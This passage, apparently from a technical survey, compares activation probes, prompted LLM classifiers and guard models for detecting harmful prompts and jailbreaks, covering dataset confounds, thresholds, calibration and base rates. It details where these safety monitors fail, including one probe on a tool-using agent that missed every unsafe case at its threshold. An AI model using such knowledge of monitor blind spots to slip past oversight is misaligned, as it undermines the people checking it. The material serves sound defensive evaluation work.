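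Wang and colleagues found that a classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on data from the datasets used for training. This classifier, naive Bayes, estimates how common each word or phrase is in the harmful and the harmless training prompts, and combines these estimates to classify a prompt. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, and was above 95% for most pairs of datasets. Vocabulary alone is therefore almost enough to tell these datasets apart, so a probe's high accuracy on them doesn't show that it uses anything more.

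Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite harmful prompts to ask for something harmless while keeping their grammar and length, for example changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten ones. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions, most of the false alarms disappeared. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the probe flagged 79% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts before rephrasing and 4% after. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned typical ways of phrasing a request. They also blame trigger words, because the probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts that sound alarming.

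Changing the probe made little difference. Logistic regression and a small non-linear network also labelled only about 23% to 30% of the rewritten prompts correctly. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all caught less than half of AdvBench. The same was true of base models, which have not been trained as chatbots. Wang and colleagues write that chatbot versions do marginally better on unfamiliar data, but in their results the base model does better for Llama and Qwen and worse only for Gemma.

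Finally, the researchers prompted three of the models to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a prompt was malicious. The models classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts correctly on each of Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. Prompted Llama-3.1-8B flagged 99.5% of the HarmBench prompts as malicious, compared with 29% for the better of the two probes on the same model. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models can recognise harm and that probes fail to use this ability.

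### Harm or source?

In all of these experiments, the harmful training texts came from one dataset and the harmless ones from another. Any consistent difference between the two datasets predicts the label, even if it has nothing to do with harm.

One such difference may explain much of the first table. The harmful training prompts were mostly questions, while Alpaca consists largely of instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". A probe that flagged questions and passed instructions would do very well on held-out prompts from these datasets. But it would miss most of AdvBench, whose harmful requests are instructions, and it would flag the questions in Dolly, such as one about the difference between hardwood and softwood. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would explain why some probes flagged more of Dolly than of HarmBench.

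The results from the first-layer probes also suggest this. These probes were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data, although a model has combined very little information from different tokens by that layer. A probe on the last token may have had little information beyond a question mark or a full stop.

Fomin trained a linear classifier on activations from Llama-3.1-8B to identify which of 18 datasets each text came from. It was right 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Most of the datasets were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the source was often enough to label a text correctly.

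To see how much a harm probe gains from this, Fomin compared its results on test texts from the datasets it was trained on with its results on whole datasets held out of training one at a time.

| Language model | AUROC, same datasets | AUROC, whole dataset held out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

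All four models look equally good and nearly perfect on the first test. The second test shows clear losses, though far smaller than those Wang and colleagues found. Fomin's probes were trained on many more sources, so no single difference between two datasets could account for all the labels.

The extra sources helped more on AdvBench than on HarmBench. On Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin's probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench when he held the datasets out one at a time. Wang and colleagues' better probe on the same model had caught 42% and 29%. AdvBench and HarmBench produce similar activations, so the probe could learn about one from the other. When Fomin held out both at once, recall over the two together fell from 71% to 45%. A new dataset is therefore a much easier test if the training data include a similar one.

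Using datasets that contain both classes doesn't fully solve the problem. On five such datasets, performance was still 12.5 points lower on average when Fomin held out the whole dataset from training. Even within one dataset, harmful and harmless texts can differ in incidental ways that may not carry over to other datasets.

Fomin also tried to remove information about the source by deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, then training the probe on what remained. Average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. Results for individual datasets ranged from a gain of 21 points to a loss of 34. Information about source and harm seems to overlap, so an engineer can't delete one without damaging the other. Six other remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, didn't close the gap.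 Fomin doesn't attribute the gap entirely to source recognition, because removing individual features that depended on particular datasets barely changed AUROC.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports the same weakness in language models fine-tuned to resist prompt attacks. Inserting a single word or symbol common in attack data raised the rate of false refusals by up to 50%. Moving a harmless task to the end of a prompt could raise its rejection rate from under 10% to as much as 90%. Any classifier trained on labelled examples can pick up such cues. A zero-shot prompt avoids this risk because it isn't fitted to a dataset, although the underlying model can have misleading biases of its own, as the tests with swear words showed.

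### Gaps in the comparison with prompting

Wang and colleagues didn't test the prompted models on the rewritten prompts or XSTest, where the probes raised many false alarms. The only harmless texts in the prompted test were from Alpaca and Dolly, and few of those sound dangerous. The results show that prompted models can tell openly harmful requests from ordinary instructions, but not whether they would recognize "How to make a bread" or the question about killing a Python process as harmless.

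Even on openly harmful requests, the gap between prompting and probes depends on the experiment. Prompting was about 70 points ahead in Wang and colleagues' experiment but 19 points ahead in Fomin's, which also took its harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. In Fomin's experiment, prompted Llama-3.1-8B caught 85.8% of these requests, and the probe caught 67.0% when its threshold was set so that both methods had a false-positive rate of 4.4%. Wang and colleagues' prompt caught over 99%. The two experiments used different prompts and perhaps different data. Fomin used 400 HarmBench requests, some of which come with a passage of context, while the percentages that Wang and colleagues report are consistent with a set of 200.

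The experiment with rephrased prompts also lacks a comparison. GPT-4o rephrased only the harmless versions, and the probes stopped flagging them. This recovery in accuracy could mean either that the probes are easily misled by phrasing or that they pass almost anything in an unfamiliar style. Rephrasing the original harmful prompts too would have separated these explanations. If the probes still flagged them, they must have been using the content to some extent, while passing them would show that they relied on phrasing and ignored the content.

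GPT-4o's rewriting may have added errors. Its instructions were to use harmless words that sound or look like the originals, with "lauder clothes" as an example replacement for "launder money". Some of the rewritten prompts are probably nonsense, and Wang and colleagues don't describe checking that all of them were harmless.

Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a single threshold, which may not suit a new dataset. The harmful texts in that dataset may all score lower than those in the training data but still higher than harmless texts. Recall would then be very low at the old threshold, but the operator could restore it by choosing a new one. AUROC would show this, but they don't report it. A badly placed threshold is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it wouldn't make a probe flag more harmless prompts than harmful ones.

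A fair test of the two methods would need several things that this one lacked:

- Harmful and harmless training texts from the same sources, preferably in pairs that share their wording, so that the source doesn't give away the label.
- Test data from a different source that also contains both classes, including benign look-alikes.
- The same test texts for the probe and the prompted model, with both thresholds set to give the same false-positive rate.
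- A text-only classifier trained on the same examples as the probe, to show how far words alone can go.

No study meets all of these conditions. The training texts of McKenzie and colleagues come close to meeting the first, because GPT-4o wrote both the high-stakes and the low-stakes texts. This may be one reason their probes did so much better on outside data. Fomin's comparison comes closest to meeting the third.

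David and Fomin tested probes on held-out datasets partly in response to Wang and colleagues. On Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.809 on HarmBench and caught 24% of it at a 1% false positive rate. Prompted probing with the malicious-or-benign question raised these figures to 0.911 and 45%. On Gemma-4-12B, it raised recall on HarmBench from 17% to 62%. A linear probe can therefore perform considerably better on an unfamiliar dataset than the early results suggest. AUROC rose by a similar amount with the meaningless classes A and B, so attack-related words in the added text weren't responsible for the gain. But David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harm itself.

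### Probes and word counts on XSTest and OR-Bench

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) compared probes with text-only classifiers on prompts whose words don't give away the label. He used four base models, three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series and one from Meta. He averaged the activations of the last eight tokens at one layer and trained a logistic regression on XSTest.

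XSTest suits this purpose because its unsafe prompts reuse the alarming words of its safe ones. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, each containing one or two kinds of safe prompt and their unsafe counterparts. He trained the probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until each group had been the test set. Memorising which words were dangerous would help the probe little, because the alarming words in the test group were different and appeared in both safe and unsafe prompts.

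He trained text-only classifiers on the same groups. One used single words (AUROC 0.679), another added pairs of adjacent words (0.680), and a third used sequences of three to five characters (0.728). Prompt length alone gave 0.508, about the same as guessing. The probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931 and beat the character classifier on every group with every model.

The probes must therefore have used something beyond the particular words in their training prompts, though it could still be fairly simple. A word counter trained on about 400 prompts can't detect that "stab" is similar to "kill", but a language model has already learned this from its own training. A small pretrained text classifier fine-tuned on the same prompts would have been a harder baseline to beat.

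Tsatsos then trained the probes on all of XSTest and tested them on 1,319 OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are labelled safe, 655 OR-Bench prompts labelled toxic, and 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The last three columns of the table give the share of each group that the probe flagged at its default probability threshold of 0.5.

| Classifier | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged | Safe but alarming prompts flagged | Ordinary instructions flagged |
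|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe on Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Probe on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% | 0% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The probes' scores fell more than the text-only classifier's when the data changed. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's lead shrank from 0.18 to 0.03, which is small enough to be due to chance. Only the probe on the largest model kept a lead of 0.20. The AUROC figures in the OR-Bench column measure how well each method separates toxic prompts from safe but alarming ones. When Tsatsos compared the toxic prompts with ordinary instructions instead, every probe scored between 0.944 and 0.998. The same probe can therefore seem excellent or mediocre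 depending on which harmless texts the researcher chooses.

These results support part of what Wang and colleagues claim. The probes responded partly to whether a prompt sounded harmful, and would have blocked roughly a third of the harmless requests that did. But the results on XSTest don't fit the claim that probes learn only surface patterns. Training data may explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues' probes had never been trained on harmless prompts with alarming words, while Tsatsos's probes had been trained almost entirely on such prompts. OR-Bench's labels add some uncertainty, because they come from the benchmark's own moderation process and some prompts labeled "safe" may be debatable.

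Tsatsos didn't prompt the models on the same texts, so his study can't show which method is better on benign look-alikes.

### Thresholds on a new dataset

A threshold chosen on one dataset can be badly wrong for another even when the probe still ranks texts fairly well. Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, then applied the same threshold to OR-Bench. The probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts there, because those prompts scored lower than the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

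This drop may be exaggerated. The probes were trained on all of XSTest, and a probe usually gives more extreme scores to its training examples than to new texts. The chosen thresholds were stricter than the default, so more than 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts must have scored above a probability of 0.5. That is more than one would expect on held-out prompts from probes with an AUROC of about 0.9. If Tsatsos took the thresholds from training scores, they would have been too strict for any new data, including new prompts in the style of XSTest.

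Fomin found a similar problem without this complication. He calculated the best threshold for each held-out dataset that contained both classes, and these ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Across all his data, the best threshold was 0.01, with an F1 of 84.8%, compared with 79.3% at the default of 0.5. On a dataset of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, F1 was 17 points lower at the default than at the best threshold. An operator would have needed labelled texts from each new source to find the best threshold.

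The error rates of prompted classifiers also change with the data. In Ghorbanpour and Fraser's tests, LLaMA-3's false-positive rate was twice as high on the hate speech dataset as on Wikipedia comments. With either method, an operator can't expect the false-positive rate from a published benchmark to hold on their own texts.

### Reusing a probe on a successor model

Developers often release new models trained from existing ones. An operator who switches to such a successor would like to keep the old probe, since replacing it means extracting new activations and training again. Tsatsos tested whether probes trained on a base model still work on two of its successors. One was the developer's own chatbot version. The other was a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by distillation, which here means fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's stronger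 R1 model.

He applied each base model's probe unchanged to the successors. He also measured the rotation of the harm direction, which runs from the average activation of XSTest's safe prompts to the average activation of its unsafe ones. The rotation is the angle between this direction in the base model and in the successor.

| Base model | AUROC on base model | AUROC on distilled model | Rotation | AUROC on chatbot version | Rotation |
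|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

AUROC on XSTest hardly changed, and the changes were not clearly related to the size of the rotation. On OR-Bench, AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

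A probe can still work when the direction it was trained to detect has turned by 35 degrees, because a linear probe measures activations only along the direction of its weights. Suppose activations had two numbers and the probe used only the first. The average unsafe and safe activations differ by (10, 0) in the base model and by (10, 6) in the successor. The harm direction has turned by 31 degrees, but the first number still differs by 10. If that number varies from text to text as much as before, the probe separates the two groups just as well as it did on the base model.

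Some rotations do more harm. If the difference had kept its length and turned by 30 degrees, it would be about (8.7, 5), and the separation along the probe's direction would be 87% of the original, which is the cosine of 30 degrees. If both classes had bell-shaped scores with equal spread, this would lower an AUROC of 0.90 only slightly, to about 0.87.

On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved on the same model, more than the 82% to 86% calculated from the angles alone. Part of the rotation was therefore probably in directions that don't affect the probe, as in the first example. Tsatsos calls this pattern exploratory because it is based on four models, and it didn't hold consistently for the chatbot versions.

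In all eight cases, a new probe trained on the successor also had a higher AUROC than the original probe had on the base model, by 0.003 to 0.052. The original probe could therefore match its earlier score on the successor and still separate the classes less well than a new probe would.

The rotation doesn't seem to reflect a change specific to how the models represent harm. Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated most of them about as much as the harm direction, and it rotated the direction for prompt length even further. The angle between two models' harm directions is therefore a poor predictor of whether a probe will still work, and an operator should test the probe on labelled texts instead.

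The evidence covers a narrow range of models. All four base models belong to the Qwen2.5 or Llama 3.1 series, and all the distilled models were made with the same DeepSeek recipe. Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good answers, because the ones he found barely differed from their base models. His 450 prompts are also too few to rule out losses of a few hundredths of AUROC.

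The probes' AUROC was almost the same on the distilled models as on the base models, but at the same threshold they flagged more safe prompts. They flagged 38–68% of OR-Bench's safe but alarming prompts on the distilled models, compared with 29–42% on the base models. An operator who kept a probe after switching to a distilled model would therefore need to choose a new threshold.

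## Precision and recall at the chosen threshold

In the invented example of 1,000 texts, 100 of them harmful, moving the threshold changes precision and recall as follows:

| Threshold | Texts flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 64 | 86% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 125 | 64% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 320 | 30% | 95% |

The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every possible threshold. Raising the threshold never increases recall and usually increases precision, but precision can fall if some of the highest-scoring texts are harmless.

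### How each method moves along the curve

A probe's score can take almost any value, so an operator can choose any point on its precision-recall curve without retraining the probe. A prompted classifier that only writes "Yes" or "No" has a single point, and the operator has to reword the prompt to get another.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) measured error rates at the chosen threshold for six open models on about 1,400 texts from seven datasets. Half of the texts were harmful, and the models answered (A) to flag a text or (B) to pass it. The precision figures below follow from the published error rates.

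| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision, 50% harmful | Precision, 1% harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 27% | 77% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 15% | 83% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 91% | 19% | 83% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 40% | 69% | 2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 46% | 10% | 82% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 85% | 52% | 1% |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged almost every text, while OLMo-2-7B missed more than half of the harmful ones. But in Fomin's experiment, which used a different prompt and different data, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged only 4.4% of harmless texts. A model's precision and recall at one threshold are therefore weak evidence of how it will behave with another prompt or dataset.

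Rewording the prompt is an unreliable way to change the balance between precision and recall. Hu tested two prompt changes on four models and three datasets. Paraphrasing the instructions rarely changed whether false positives or false negatives were more common. Swapping which letter stood for "flag" and which for "do not flag" reversed this in four cases, all with Gemma-2-9B or OLMo-2-7B, even though the definition of harm stayed the same.

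An operator who can read the logits can get a full precision-recall curve from the same prompt. Some companies don't expose logits. Hu, for example, got only a verdict and a stated confidence from OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini. Guard models that list the violated categories also don't output a score for each one, but *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers* (2025) shows how to calculate these scores from the token probabilities.

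### Whether a score of 0.9 means 90%

A score is calibrated if it matches how often texts with that score are harmful, so that 90% of the texts scoring 0.9 are harmful. An operator can rank texts without calibrated scores, but needs them to calculate a threshold from how bad each kind of error is. If missing a harmful text is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag every text with a probability of harm above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. With uncalibrated scores, a threshold of 0.1 could flag far too many texts or far too few.

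Researchers usually report the expected calibration error. They group a model's verdicts by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model is 95% confident in 80 verdicts and gets 60 (75%) of them right, and is 60% confident in another 20 and gets 11 (55%) right. The error is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 percentage points.

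Hu used the probability of the chosen letter as each model's confidence, and all six models were overconfident. The calibration error ranged from 13 points for OLMo-2-7B to 37 for Llama-3.1-8B. OLMo-2-7B also had the lowest recall, so a well-calibrated model can still miss many harmful texts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error was 3 points on harmful texts and 73 on harmless ones. Its overall error would therefore be close to 73 points on traffic that is almost all harmless.

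Guard models have the same problem. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them, and every one had an average error above 10 points.

The standard remedy, temperature scaling, divides the logit score by a constant T before converting it to a probability. Hu found that T = 2.7 worked best for OLMo-2-7B and T = 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 5.0 converts to 0.99 without scaling, 0.86 with T = 2.7 and 0.64 with T = 9.0. Across the six models, scaling cut the calibration error to between a sixth and just over a third of its original size. Scaling doesn't change the order of the texts or any of the verdicts.

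Hu chose T on half of the texts and tested it on the other half. Liu and colleagues chose it on XSTest and applied it to other datasets, where it helped much less. For Llama Guard, the average error on prompts fell only from 28.5 to 26.3 points. The labelled texts used to choose T should therefore come from the traffic the operator wants to classify. Liu and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels, which measures a model's bias on an empty input and corrects for it. The method lowered Llama Guard's error to 25.8 points but raised WildGuard's from 14.4 to 24.1.

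### Confidence that a model states in words

An operator can also ask the model how confident it is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that stated confidence can be well calibrated when token probabilities are not, and vice versa. Hu asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 10, which was better calibrated than the token probabilities for all six models, with errors of 4 to 19 points. But the token probabilities were better at showing which verdicts were wrong.

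*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters output near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. This is compatible with Hu's result. A model that outputs 80% confidence every time and is right 80% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence can't separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones and gives the operator almost no choice of threshold.

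Reasoning before the verdict may inflate a model's confidence and harm its calibration, as Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) found in their moderation tests in *LLM Performance Predictors*.

### Calibration of probes

Logistic regression tends to give calibrated scores on data like its training data, because its training loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the actual share of harmful texts. The scores can be far off on other data. McKenzie and colleagues found their probes imperfectly calibrated, so their cascade treated texts near the middle of the ranking as uncertain, rather than texts with scores near 0.5.

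Fomin's results suggest how large the error can be. F1 is twice the number of harmful texts flagged, divided by the number of texts flagged plus the number of harmful texts. Flagging one more text with probability p of being harmful adds 2p to the top and 1 to the bottom, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. Fomin's best F1 on unfamiliar datasets was 84.8%, which a calibrated probe would have reached with a threshold of about 0.42. His probe's threshold was 0.01, which means that many texts with scores near zero were harmful.

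A well-calibrated probe loses its calibration when the base rate changes. Suppose a probe is calibrated on data in which half the texts are harmful. Among texts scoring 0.9, nine are harmful for each harmless one. If only 1% of incoming texts are harmful, harmless texts are 99 times as common relative to harmful ones as they were in the calibration data, so the ratio becomes 9 to 99. A text scoring 0.9 then has a 9 / 108, or about 8%, probability of being harmful. At a base rate of 0.1%, the probability is less than 1%.

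An operator can correct for a change in the share of harmful content by subtracting a constant from the logit score, or from the bias term b in a linear probe. If the share falls from 50% to 1%, the constant is ln 99, or about 4.6. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it only divides the logit.

### Precision at three base rates

At a 1% false-positive rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and their best language-model classifier caught 55%. The table applies these rates to one million texts, assuming they also hold for harmful content.

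| Share harmful | Harmful texts | Caught at 43% recall | Caught at 55% recall | False alarms | Precision at 43% recall | Precision at 55% recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 500,000 | 215,000 | 275,000 | 5,000 | 98% | 98% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 4,300 | 5,500 | 9,900 | 30% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 430 | 550 | 9,990 | 4% | 5% |

At a base rate of 1%, for example, the probe's precision is 4,300 / (4,300 + 9,900), or 30%. Both classifiers raise the same number of false alarms because the comparison fixes their false-positive rate, but the language-model classifier catches 12 more of every 100 harmful texts than the probe.

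### Blocking and human review

If 0.1% of texts were harmful, automatic blocking with the probe would stop about 23 harmless texts for every harmful one. For half of the blocked texts to be harmful, the probe would need a false-positive rate of about 0.04%, or one harmless text in 2,300, with the same recall. In practice, a threshold that strict would also catch fewer harmful texts.

If flagged texts go to human reviewers instead, a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't block anyone. At a base rate of 1%, reviewers would read about three texts for each harmful one they found. At 0.1%, they would read about 24. In both cases, 57% of the harmful texts would never reach the reviewers. Lowering the threshold would catch more, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest false-positive rates of 20% to 40% when a flag only triggers further analysis. At 20%, about 200,000 of a million texts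 would need a second check, which is more practical for another model than for people.

Operators can also send reviewers the model's least confident verdicts. When Hu removed the least confident half, the error rate fell from 17% to 8% for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 32% to 25% for OLMo-2-7B. Bachar and colleagues trained a separate classifier to estimate whether each verdict was right, and set its threshold to minimise the combined cost of errors and reviews. They assumed that misses and false alarms cost the same, and that a review costs about 64% as much as either.

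For many operators these two errors don't cost the same. Google, for example, weights them separately when it evaluates probes for its Gemini models. Hu's formula also allows for this:

cost = (1 − b) × false-positive rate + b × λ × (1 − recall)

Hu compares six models by weighted error, which sets how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm. OLMo-2-7B has the lowest weighted error when at most 5% of texts are harmful. But when 1% are harmful and a miss counts the same as a false alarm, its weighted error is 0.10, while that of a classifier that flags nothing is 0.01. Flagging reduces weighted error only if a miss counts more than the false alarms raised for each harmful text caught. For OLMo-2-7B at this base rate, a miss would have to count at least 21 times as much as a false alarm. For McKenzie and colleagues' probe, the figure is 2.3 at a base rate of 1% and 23 at 0.1%.

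### Failures that AUROC hides

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internals, including a linear probe, on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It used twelve kinds of jailbreak as the harmful prompts and set the thresholds on harmless prompts from real users. The table gives averages over the twelve kinds for the linear probe and for MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of stored harmful and harmless examples.

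| Model | Detector | AUROC | Recall, 5% false positives | Recall, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | Linear probe | 0.950 | 71% | 36% |
| | MTK | 0.935 | 57% | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B | Linear probe | 0.938 | 68% | 42% |
| | MTK | 0.962 | 74% | 17% |
| Mistral-7B | Linear probe | 0.881 | 51% | 29% |
| | MTK | 0.943 | 61% | 16% |
| Vicuna-7B | Linear probe | 0.889 | 40% | 19% |
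| | MTK | 0.912 | 55% | 37% |

At a 1% false positive rate, no detector caught more than 42% of jailbreaks on average. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, MTK had a higher AUROC than the linear probe but caught far fewer jailbreaks at this threshold, so an operator who needed few false positives and chose by AUROC would have picked the worse detector.

The averages also hide cases where a detector missed most jailbreaks of a given kind. For 11 of the 16 pairs of detector and model, recall at the 5% threshold was below 20% on at least one kind of jailbreak, even though the AUROC for that kind was 0.85 or more. In one case on Llama-3-8B, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 but a recall of 0.2%.

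A classifier can have a high AUROC and still miss every harmful text at the chosen threshold. Suppose every harmful text scores higher than 94% of the harmless texts but lower than the other 6%. AUROC is then 0.94, but recall is zero at a threshold that flags 5% of harmless texts and 100% at one that flags just over 6%. MTK came close to this pattern on Llama-2-7B, where its recall on one kind of jailbreak rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

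*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a similar failure with a probe that monitored a model as it used software tools. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases with unsafe behaviour. Gao had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance and therefore considers the test too small.

Part of the gap arises because AUROC was calculated on single attempts, while each case had ten attempts and any of them could raise an alarm. If a classifier has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each of ten independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. False alarms also accumulate when an operator checks a conversation after every message, although those checks would not be fully independent.

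*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) uses log-space AUROC, which gives more weight to strict thresholds than ordinary AUROC does. It averages recall over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale. Rates from 0.1% to 1% get half the weight, compared with less than 1% in ordinary AUROC. Random guessing scores about 2% on log-space AUROC and 50% on ordinary AUROC.

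He et al. compared two probes on conversations about biology, including some in which users sought help with weapons. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes had similar AUROC values of 97.4% and 98.2%, but the better probe's log-space AUROC was about 17% higher, and its recall at a 1% false positive rate was about 36% higher. On the six test sets from McKenzie et al., the same kind of probe had an average AUROC of 95.7% and an average log-space AUROC of 66.5%.

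Log-space AUROC is less sensitive to chance than recall at a single threshold, but it still requires many harmless texts. In the smallest of those six test sets, one false alarm gives a false-positive rate of 2.3%. About two thirds of the logarithmic range lies below that rate, where the test can't distinguish one threshold from another.

### Setting the threshold on local data

Precision measured on a balanced test set doesn't apply to live traffic, where harmful content is rarer. Adjusting for the lower base rate works only if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, and they often change when a threshold is applied to a new dataset.

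Tehabsim and colleagues used instructions from the Dolly dataset to set a threshold at which the linear probe on Llama-2-7B would flag 5% of harmless texts, but it flagged 19.8% of the harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat. With a recall of 95% and a base rate of 1%, precision would be 16% at the intended false-positive rate but is 5% at the actual rate. Setting the threshold on other ToxicChat prompts lowered the false-positive rate to 4.0% and raised precision to 15%, but recall fell to 71%.

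To set a threshold on local data, an operator can follow these steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent texts and score them with the classifier.
2. Label the highest-scoring texts and remove the harmful ones. If harm is rare, nearly all the remaining texts are harmless.
3. Set the threshold so that the intended share of the harmless texts scores above it. For a 1% limit and 2,000 harmless texts, that is 20 texts.
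4. Test the threshold on a separate sample, and repeat the procedure when the model, the prompt or the traffic changes.

The third step only estimates the false-positive rate, and the true rate could be higher. Gao describes a method with a safety margin. If the threshold equals the highest score among m harmless texts, the chance that more than 5% of future harmless texts will exceed it is at most 0.95ᵐ. This bound falls below 5% when m reaches 59. The same confidence requires 299 texts for a 1% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit. With 2,000 texts and a 1% limit, the operator could let 12 texts score above the threshold instead of 20, which is 1% of 2,000. These numbers hold only if the texts are independent and come from the same source as the live traffic.

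Precision is easy to measure because reviewers only have to label a sample of flagged texts. Recall is harder because reviewers also have to look for harmful texts among the unflagged ones. At a base rate of 0.1% and a recall of 43%, about one in 1,700 unflagged texts is harmful, so reviewers would have to read thousands to find a few. They can find missed texts faster by sampling more heavily just below the threshold and adjusting for this when they estimate recall.

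The procedure works equally well for a probe's score and for a prompted classifier's logit score.

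## How results differ between open-weight model families

A model family is a series of models that a developer releases under one name, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen. Models from different families usually differ in other ways too, such as number of parameters, generation, or alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. A fair comparison of families has to hold these factors constant, but few studies do.

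### Scoring a prompt by how the model would begin its reply

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, tested eight open models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, three of Qwen2.5, two of its successor Qwen3, and Microsoft's Phi-4. Despite its name, Prefix Probing doesn't train a classifier on activations. It relies on the tendency of chatbots to answer harmful prompts with a refusal such as "I can't assist" and harmless ones with an agreement such as "Sure!" The method measures how likely the model is to begin in either way:

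1. Software adds a prepared opening after the user's prompt. It does this separately for five refusals and five agreements.
2. The model computes the log probability of each token in the opening, and the software averages these.
3. The software averages the results for the five refusals and, separately, for the five agreements.
4. The score is the refusal average minus the agreement average. The software flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold.

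Suppose the refusal openings average −0.4 after a harmful prompt and the agreement openings average −3.0, so the score is the difference, 2.6. After a harmless prompt, the averages might be −3.0 and −0.5, giving a score of −2.5. If the model must process the prompt anyway to answer it, the only extra work is processing the few tokens in each opening.

Each model needs its own openings. To find them, Yang and colleagues took 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts from the training data of Aegis 1.0, the predecessor of Aegis 2.0. They built candidate openings one token at a time from tokens to which the model assigned high probability, and kept the candidates whose average log probability differed most between harmful and harmless prompts.

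The benefit of this search depended on the model. Replacing handwritten openings with searched ones raised AUROC from 0.685 to 0.871 on Llama-3.1-8B but only from 0.912 to 0.915 on Qwen2.5-72B. On Qwen3-8B, the handwritten openings scored 0.299, which is worse than guessing, while the searched ones scored 0.840. Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before they reply, so it may be unnatural for them to begin with an ordinary refusal. Some of the openings that worked best on Qwen3-32B look like nonsense, such as the word fragment "denison". Openings found on a small model usually worked on larger models of the same family, but they transferred poorly between reasoning models and ordinary chatbots.

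For comparison, Yang and colleagues prompted each model to classify the same texts. The prompt asked for a verdict, a risk score, a list of risk categories and a short reason, and told the model to answer "unsafe" if a text could violate any safety policy. They also tested three other methods that use a model's internal numbers:

- HSF trains a small classifier on activations, so it is the only probe in the comparison.
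- FJD uses the model's confidence in the first token of its reply.
- Perplexity measures how improbable the prompt itself is to the model.

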